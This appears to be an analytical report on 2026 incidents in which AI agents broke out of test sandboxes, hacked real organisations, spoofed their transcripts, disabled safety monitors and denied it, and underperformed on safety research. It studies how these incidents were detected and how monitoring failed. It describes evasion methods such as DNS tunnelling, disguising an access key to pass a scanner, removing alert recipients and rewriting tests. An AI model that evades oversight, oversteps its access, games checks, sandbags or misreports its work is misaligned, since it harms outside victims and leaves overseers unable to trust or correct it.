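The copy of the message board is slightly more open to tampering. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines that ran the package store, so the agents could have deleted or rewritten messages first. METR thinks this is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and the attempts to delete messages that METR saw had failed. However, METR had no transcripts from after 13 July, so it could not check them for later attempts.

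### OpenAI's assurance about its logs

OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR's report, published the same day, says that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts. These statements appear to contradict each other.

They are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. In a spoofed call, the log correctly stores the reply that the model received, but the reply itself is false. METR notes that the trick did not let agents see any output that is missing from the transcript. A spoofed transcript is therefore still useful for studying the model's reasoning, because it accurately records what the model read, but it doesn't accurately record what the computer did.

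OpenAI may also have had other logs or other attempts in mind. Its sentence comes from a discussion of training and follows a list of different tampering methods. The ExploitGym scorer never read transcripts, so spoofing could not have changed its verdicts. It's less likely that OpenAI's monitors use a cleaner record, because METR guesses that a model checking these runs would have read the same kind of transcript METR received.

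None of these readings would reassure someone who relies on a monitor, because a spoofed entry could show the monitor a harmless command instead of the one that ran. OpenAI's sentence is defensible if it means that nobody edited the stored logs, but wrong if it means that the logs always showed what the agents had done. OpenAI could clear this up by saying which logs it meant and by comparing the 96 transcripts with records made outside the containers, such as network traffic.

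The agents discussed their tampering openly in their chain of thought, so a monitor that also read it would have had plenty of warning. METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The chain of thought doesn't pass through the software that the agents interfered with, so for now it is harder to falsify than the rest of the transcript.

### A suspect model as the analyst

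Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Safeguards against hacking at first blocked some of the analysis, as they had for Hugging Face's own staff, and OpenAI had to provide a version of Sol without those safeguards.

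Sol agents, many of which directed other agents, searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The humans read selected passages, mostly ones Sol had picked out. They didn't have time to read much of what Sol found about large joint projects or team structures.

METR lists several mistakes that it caught, some of them only after a while:

- An analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart.
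- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, which sorted the board's messages by project, could not reliably tell attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

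Some results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Sol found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

Errors like these are partly random, but METR also found a more worrying, consistent bias. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it replied that the first summary may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

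METR concludes that Sol may have made the agents look less deceptive, and their teamwork more impressive, than they really were. This weakens the finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving people, because that finding depends on Sol's judgement of what counts as deception. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but METR does not say how they formed it. The findings about the size of the message board and the rush to join the attack are much more reliable, because simple text searches and Hugging Face's logs support them.

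The investigators could not rule out that Sol lied to them. It had worked with other agents on things it knew were forbidden, and reading their messages might have encouraged it to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have. A complete cover-up is hard to reconcile with the results, because Sol reported that about 700 agents had joined an attack and nearly a hundred had falsified their records, even though some of the agents it was reading ran on Sol itself. Selective leniency would be much harder to detect.

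Investigators could check the analyst better by planting transcripts with known deceptions among the real ones and counting how many the analyst reports. They could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer. OpenAI could have allowed this and kept the raw reasoning in-house by running an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face had.

Limits on the investigators' access caused smaller problems. They could read the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises but did much of their writing elsewhere. As a result, they lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they quoted, and they could not confirm whether KAM1196A sacrificed its run after other agents pressed it to.

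METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. But no person could have covered this material in six days, and without Sol the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account for much longer.

### The model that nobody could question

OpenAI had locked the internal research model's weights by 23 July, six days before the investigators arrived. It told them its own researchers could not use the model either.

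Although a new copy of the model would not remember what happened in July, investigators could load a stored transcript up to a chosen moment and ask the model to explain its next step, or change one fact and see whether it still took that step. METR does not know, for example, why agents that worked so hard to falsify their commands seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. The agents may have learned this assumption in training or from the ExploitGym paper. The model's own explanation could be wrong, but it would give investigators a hypothesis to test.

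GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it is a poor substitute for the other model. It made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI had trained the other model to be unusually persistent.

Locking the model was right in the first days, while OpenAI was still rebuilding the systems meant to contain it. But asking the model questions is much less dangerous than giving it another hacking test. Investigators could run it on a machine with no network connection, give it no working tools, and answer its commands with prepared text. It would then have no direct way to attack anything, although somebody would still have to guard the weights.

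OpenAI says it will consider bringing its locked models back into use case by case, with restrictions on their environment and network access. This model might therefore be studied later, but METR had to publish without such a study.

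## Searches through old test runs: Anthropic, Meta and Google

METR knew which week of OpenAI's transcripts to ask for because Hugging Face had already reported a break-in. Anthropic had no victim's complaint to guide its search, and did not know that its own agents had broken into anyone's systems when OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began searching its stored cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified break-ins at three organisations by 24 July, according to its report of 30 July.

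A retrospective review is meant to find incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic had a lot of unread material to search. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, it had generally run automated checks on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

### How Anthropic searched

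Reviewers first have to choose which runs to search. Anthropic chose 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the agent could have reached the internet. People could not read that many, so Anthropic had AI agents search them. Searching for alarming keywords would have helped little, because an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to steal passwords and break into machines, so nearly every transcript would have matched.

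A harmful run differs from a normal one mainly in who owns the machine under attack. The transcript may not show who the owner is, since test designers try to make their fictional companies look real. But reviewers, unlike the agent, can compare an address with the list of machines built for the test, look up its owner, and ask the owner for logs. These checks are the main reason to confirm each case by hand, though Anthropic has not described its own checks in detail.

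Six runs remained, belonging to three incidents. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no boundaries.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had the same exercise, which was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and came across a real business with a nearly identical name.

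The agent noted that this was a real website and attacked it. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the site no longer responded. Anthropic's July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data, but not the deletion, which became public in September.

In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

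The agent also found accounts on the site with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Those agents may have come from Anthropic's own parallel runs or from another developer. In one of Irregular's tests, OpenAI's agents also broke into a real website because it shared a name with a fictional target. Anthropic has not named the company its agents attacked, so outsiders cannot check whether both developers' agents attacked the same one.

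### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that staff at the fictional company would install a certain software package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the staff to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible if the registry was also part of the simulation.

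The registry was real, and the agent spent most of its run trying to get an account there. It needed an email address and thought it would need a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to buy a number. It tried credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found an email provider that did not require a phone number.

Early on, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and because the date on the machines was in 2026, which it thought was staged.

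The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One system leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system. The agent had no prior knowledge of that company. It took the 15 systems for scripted actors in the exercise, and was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

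### The research model whose target shut down

The third agent ran on an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The machine the agent was supposed to attack was set to shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent searched for it and reached the internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this agent tested whether the internet was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens on the question and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and believed the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It then broke into one company's application. More than 400 actions after it began attacking nearby machines, it saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

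In July, Anthropic called it an encouraging sign that its newest model had stopped without being told, but warned that three incidents were no basis for comparing models. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

### The connection that Irregular left open

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In its July account, Anthropic does not explain what each company had believed, but it admits that either could have found the problem earlier by testing the connections before the exercises began or by reading the logs more thoroughly. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, an Irregular spokesperson praised Anthropic's transparency and said that Irregular's own investigation was continuing.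 Axios corrected its article to make clear that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had used a route that was already open.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an agent reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model. The research model's reasoning mentions June 2026 as the current date, so the route was probably open for about five months before anyone noticed.

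Irregular also tested agents for other developers. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had reached the internet during an Irregular test and hacked a company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular said it was the same fault as in Anthropic's tests. Six days before Meta's announcement, Anthropic had urged other developers to search their old runs, so Meta may have found the incident that way. Associated Press does not report who noticed it first.

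On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, and it is unclear whether the company had found the hacks in its own search or learned of them from Irregular.

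A developer that searches its old test runs may be collecting evidence against itself, and it can avoid that legal risk by not looking. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, as saying that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. His claim is too strong for countries such as the United States, where prosecutors can choose their cases, but a developer there may still face some legal risk.

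### The January incident and the wider search

Anthropic found the fourth incident partly by luck. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across more runs with internet access, which the July search had missed. One of them contained a break-in.

Anthropic's wording suggests that this run was never among the 141,000 examined in the July search, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* gives the impression that the search had looked at it and failed to recognise it. If the run was left out, reading the runs more carefully would not have helped, because the mistake was in deciding which tests could have reached the internet. Anthropic had to decide that without a reliable record of which tests were online, and the lack of such a record had also caused the incidents.

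The agent in the January run used an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The agent recognised this and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going, and the agent tried to quit seven more times.

In between, the agent looked for other ways to finish and found an outsider's machine. A password in a file on that machine gave it administrator rights. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's private information. It stopped when it had used up its budget. The agent never called its surroundings a simulation, but it usually described the machines as part of the exercise. It mentioned that they might belong to someone unrelated in only about 1% of its reasoning passages.

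Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result does not cover the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic was assessing separately.

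Finding the known incidents again is a reasonable check, but it is easy to pass. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The incidents discovered first are probably also the easiest to find, and the people who designed the new search already knew about them. A run in which an agent damaged Anthropic's internal systems without going online might never have reached the second pass.

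Reading a random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts would not rule out a few missed incidents either. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident, but that could still mean almost 472,000 transcripts. Reviewers would learn more by planting copies of the known incidents, with the obvious clues removed, and counting how many the search found.

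The AI reader is another weak point because it may adopt the agent's point of view, as METR's analyst did. Anthropic tested this with a different tool, a monitor that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the agent's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript could miss some incidents, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the agent had written about the harm it was doing. A careful search would check each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

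Anthropic also searched the recent tests it had run itself and published the results in August. In the tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no agent that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that agents had used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,501. That isn't necessarily the rate at which Claude breaks into real companies' systems during hacking tests.

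But most of these runs probably gave the agent little reason to attack an outsider, because it had a working target inside the sandbox. At least three of the four incidents Anthropic found began after an agent had lost its target or failed to get the flag from it. To find out how often a model attacks outsiders when it has both the opportunity and a reason, Anthropic would have to count only the runs in which the connection was open and the agent was stuck, and it has not published that number.

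Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, so they are closer to one event than to four. How alarming they are depends on how many times Anthropic ran that exercise with the connection open. Opus 4.7 broke in every time if there were four attempts, but 1% of the time if there were 400. The count also leaves out agents that attacked a real organisation and failed.

The wider search shows that the fraction is a poor measure of how safe the agents are. With the January case, the total is seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The fraction fell nearly 3,000-fold between July and September because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work in which a break-in was never likely.

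Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5, about one in five. This isn't a fair comparison either, because that test deliberately allowed internet access and counted more kinds of behaviour. But it suggests that one in 23,501 is far too low a guess for an agent that is online and persistently trying to finish a hard task.

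### Operational failure or model misbehaviour

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its agents had received false information about their surroundings and an instruction to attack, and had then attacked what they could reach.

Several security specialists also emphasize containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, argues that the lessons are the same as those of the Hugging Face attack, which he had called more of a containment story than an attacker story. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, another security company, says that "a model’s own judgement is not a containment control". He wants test networks to block outgoing connections unless somebody has approved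 them. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the advice is sound and would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

Models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all broke into real systems during tests that Irregular ran, so a quirk in Claude's training can't be the whole explanation. The designers of Anthropic's exercises also made mistakes besides the network connection. They chose a company name that belonged to a real business, set one target to shut down after a day, and gave the agents no boundaries. The January agent tried eight times to stop, but the software kept it running.

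The best evidence on the other side is what the agents did after they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 is the simplest case because it wrote that the website and the users were real, and then deleted an account. It may have assumed that the company had agreed to take part, but in the original run it hardly considered whether it had permission.

Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because it kept writing that the internet was simulated. To see whether the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed the outputs the agent had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, since the copies had not been told that they were in a simulation and were answering a direct question.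 Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain by the instructions alone. The agent also had many chances to question whether the exercise still made sense, such as when it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

Anthropic revised its explanation in stages. By 31 August it was describing both an operational failure and two faults in the models. In September it named the faults "biased reasoning", meaning that the agents read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written. The first report had relied on the agents' chain of thought, in which the agents had an explanation for everything they did.

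The later view is better supported, but the earlier one may still be right about prevention. The open connection explains how the agents could reach other people's computers, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company or why the research model stopped when it did. The difference matters most when an agent is given internet access on purpose, as in the UK institute's test and in much ordinary work, because closing the connection is not an option.

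Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address both problems. Testers must check before every test that the network is sealed, and must confirm that the task can be solved. They should also tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent told that it has no access can conclude that any connection it finds is fake, while an instruction not to access the internet still applies if it finds one.

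### The false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed an incident from 18 July involving Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a homicide. The form was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

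The agent did not have to break into anything, because the website exists to receive tips. A program that searches for stolen passwords or attack code would therefore find nothing wrong with the transcript. Reviewers would have to notice that the information was false and that a real detective might read it. This run was either left out of the September search or not considered serious enough to report. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but does not explain how the company eventually found the run.

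### Tens of thousands of episodes

The publicly known incidents are a small part of what developers have been finding. The Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 26 September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months, and that the total could grow much larger. The number came from unnamed sources, and neither company has published a breakdown.

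The sources covered a very broad range of behaviour, including agents that escaped from sandboxes, hijacked websites, set up message boards, wrote their own prompts, or tried to get past monitors. They counted both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. Some of the tests were red-teaming exercises, in which a developer tries to make its model misbehave so that it can fix the problem before release. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

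Even a low rate of episodes can produce such a total. Mills's sources said that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. She also cites the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could pass only by escaping. At that rate, a million runs of the same test would produce 15,000 episodes, even if no agent accessed a real company's systems. A developer that tests its models harshly will also report more episodes than one that hardly tests them.

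The backlog doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim to have found only four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was looking for harm on the scale of a break-in at a real organisation, while the sources counted anything an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Those standards are far apart, and cases like the Philadelphia tip would meet the second but not the first. According to Mills, some OpenAI staff expect later disclosures to be less severe than the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders could judge that better if the companies published how many of the episodes reached someone else's system.

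## Incidents caught by monitoring during training and internal use

Anthropic had the record of its January break-in for about seven months before anybody read it. Developers have noticed other incidents within minutes or days, because a monitor raised an alert or a person saw what an agent had just done. Investigators then usually still have access to the model and its working environment, and sometimes to the person who set the task, so they can test an explanation by experiment. But an alert often shows only that something is wrong, and the people who receive it may mistake the incident for a different kind of problem.

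### Mining cryptocurrency on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident that occurred while a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. The team's first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others looked like traffic from a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses a computer's processors to earn digital money. The team assumed that somebody had misconfigured the network or broken in from outside.

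The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had caused the traffic by opening a remote-access channel from a cloud server to an outside address and by using processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for either.

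The mining traffic coincided with the agent's activity over many episodes, which is good evidence that the agent's actions caused it. The team has less evidence for its further claim that the behaviour arose spontaneously from reinforcement learning. The paper does not include the agent's commands, its reasoning or the destination of the money. The team also does not discuss whether the agent might have installed a software package with a hidden miner, which would have produced similar traffic at the same times. It pooled its logs to sort the unsafe behaviour into categories, but does not report the number of episodes.

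### A model that would not give up

OpenAI's first case came from a model it had built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when OpenAI let staff use the model under monitoring.

In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead tried to follow the contest's rules, under which entrants submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted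 its results.

Detecting an incident early does not help much when the harm comes from publication. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In a second case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the servers behind a test. A scanner blocked its code for containing an access key, and the model disguised the key to get past it. The model told the user it was doing this and wrote the same in its reasoning.

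OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but each step in a sequence that gets around a restriction can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI withdrew the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run while it is in progress. If the run seems to be working around a restriction, the monitor can pause it and ask the user to review it. OpenAI also found that the model retained instructions less well as runs grew longer, and trained it to improve. The AI blogger thezvi objected that the company seems to have simply accepted that its models will try to escape their sandboxes.

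Because OpenAI still had the model, it could test the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. OpenAI said the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no numbers, and the model did not always repeat what it had done before.

The "low severity" category also includes incidents that a security team would want to know about. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

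OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. The day it published this, its security team found Hugging Face credentials in the account that its agents had used for storage. The statement could still be accurate, because it was about staff using long-running models and the attack came out of a cybersecurity test.

### The alert rules since August

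OpenAI had already been monitoring its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning, and passed suspicious ones to people. Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months, raising about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level.

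OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had not applied its monitoring to every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

In the replacement system, small detectors check the model's activations at every token it writes. If they find something suspicious, they pass the run to a series of automated investigators that are more powerful but use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the run as a whole for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

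OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

The August rule reverses the burden of proof. If it had been in force on 27 June, and the system had given that day's alert top priority, OpenAI's responders would have had to pause the run instead of letting it continue, because the alert was correct.

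Under the rule, the first half hour starts when the monitoring system detects something, so an agent it misses can continue indefinitely. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations when they involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, which gives OpenAI a strong reason not to extend it to weaker models.

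Monitoring depends partly on what models write as their reasoning, which may not reflect their real motivations. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

### 20 September: a quick alert and a slow stop

A month later, an agent in a training run got past one of OpenAI's network filters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the model as an internal research model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that its task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web.

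The agent's searches returned nothing useful. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. It then downloaded a stored copy of the benchmark and looked for the answer there. When that failed too, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request.

The block did not cover DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent found that it could use DNS to send questions to the chatbot. It asked for the capital of France and got the answer Paris. It then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. The other four were about ways to search the web, fetch websites or set up a wider connection, so by then the agent was trying to extend its access as well as find its answer.

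Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether it was supposed to. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Detection was therefore twice as fast as OpenAI's target. The response took about five times as long as the August rule allows, assuming that the alert had top priority. An agent that escapes into someone else's network can do a lot in that time. The automatic stop may have made things worse, because staff who expect the system to halt dangerous runs can easily assume that a run is safe if it is still going.

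OpenAI learned of this incident while it was happening. In July, its agents had been accessing Hugging Face's servers for days before the company knew. This time, OpenAI could list what the agent had sent and publish an account within five days. Stopping a run leaves it unclear what the agent would have done with a wider connection, but investigators could find out by continuing the saved run inside a sealed copy of the environment.

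OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the fix. It also gave up training this model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". In this run, at least, the scoring did not reward the behaviour, so any explanation based on training has to identify another cause.

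### October: agents that weakened the monitoring

The next two cases involved ordinary programming. OpenAI disclosed them on 20 October on its Alignment Research Blog, and neither affected anyone outside the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest retelling.

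On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' Slack feedback into evaluation tasks and told it not to post anything on Slack. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the instruction caused trouble 82 messages later, when the agent was repairing software whose safety monitor had stalled. At first, the agent correctly decided that the ban on messages did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent to which it had given part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts.

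The first agent then reversed its decision and told the subagent to turn off the alerts. The subagent removed everyone from the list of recipients, so the monitor kept recording its findings but no person received them. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was accurate but omitted that the alerts had been turned off.

On 6 October, a developer asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a program from a reference version while keeping the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference code had no monitor, and both agents took that as permission to remove the one in the developer's program. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent.

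Astra reported the job as finished without mentioning any of this. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitor, it answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

OpenAI calls that answer false. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher there, wrote that Astra "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Gulf News is more cautious, saying the findings do not establish deliberate deception. The agent almost certainly knew it was removing the monitor, because it had just rewritten the test for it. There is a small chance that it used "enabled" in a narrower sense, perhaps meaning that the monitor had not been switched on.

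OpenAI is considering whether the models were so focused on finishing the task that they failed to see why the monitoring mattered, or whether they tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify it. It says "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior".

In both cases the agents considered whether to keep the safeguard and then found a reason not to, so neither case was a simple oversight. In the first case, the agent remembered an old instruction but stretched it to cover something it had already decided was exempt, which resembles what Anthropic called biased reasoning in its own incidents. However, neither agent is known to have taken advantage of the lack of monitoring. Agents also often leave out other required code, such as backup routines, without anyone reporting it as misalignment. These two cases came to light because they involved monitors, so they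 can't show that the models treat monitors differently from other required code.

OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, in which two versions of a task differ in one respect. For example, a safety monitor might be in the agent's way in one version, and a component it has no other reason to remove might be in its way in the other. If agents removed both equally often, carelessness would be the better explanation. OpenAI also plans to restart the agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and it plans to examine their activations. It can run these tests because both models are still in use, unlike the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

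### What the alert rules did not cover

Neither October case received P0, OpenAI's highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically. According to Help Net Security, only P0 alerts page the security team immediately. The strict half-hour deadline is for critical alerts, so it would not have applied to an agent that had just cut off a set of safety alerts.

The lower rating is defensible if severity means immediate damage, but a program without a monitor may run for months, and any harm it does would come later and without an alert. OpenAI says it had seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring switched off. The agent itself was still monitored. The Vanguard USA quotes a definition, published by three US agencies on 16 October, under which significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight count as a control incident. Both October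 cases seem to fit this definition.

Some monitors are harder for an agent to remove. Monitoring for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, runs in the service that handles requests to the model, which SMARTmania describes as out of the agent's reach. Monitoring of evaluations is easier to switch off, partly because OpenAI does not require it for weaker models, so the software has to allow unmonitored runs. OpenAI is working on a system that would end any run whose category lacks an approved monitoring plan. It has also specifically instructed Auto-Review, an automated check on all internal use of Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get round security measures, so the new instructions may not be enough alone.

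Monitors can also miss misbehaviour that is fully visible to them. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quoted another OpenAI disclosure. Researchers had noticed that, during safety research, Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most sessions Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

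OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when described as capabilities work. Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly. People noticed the behavior before any monitor detected it, and the time period set by OpenAI's rule never began.

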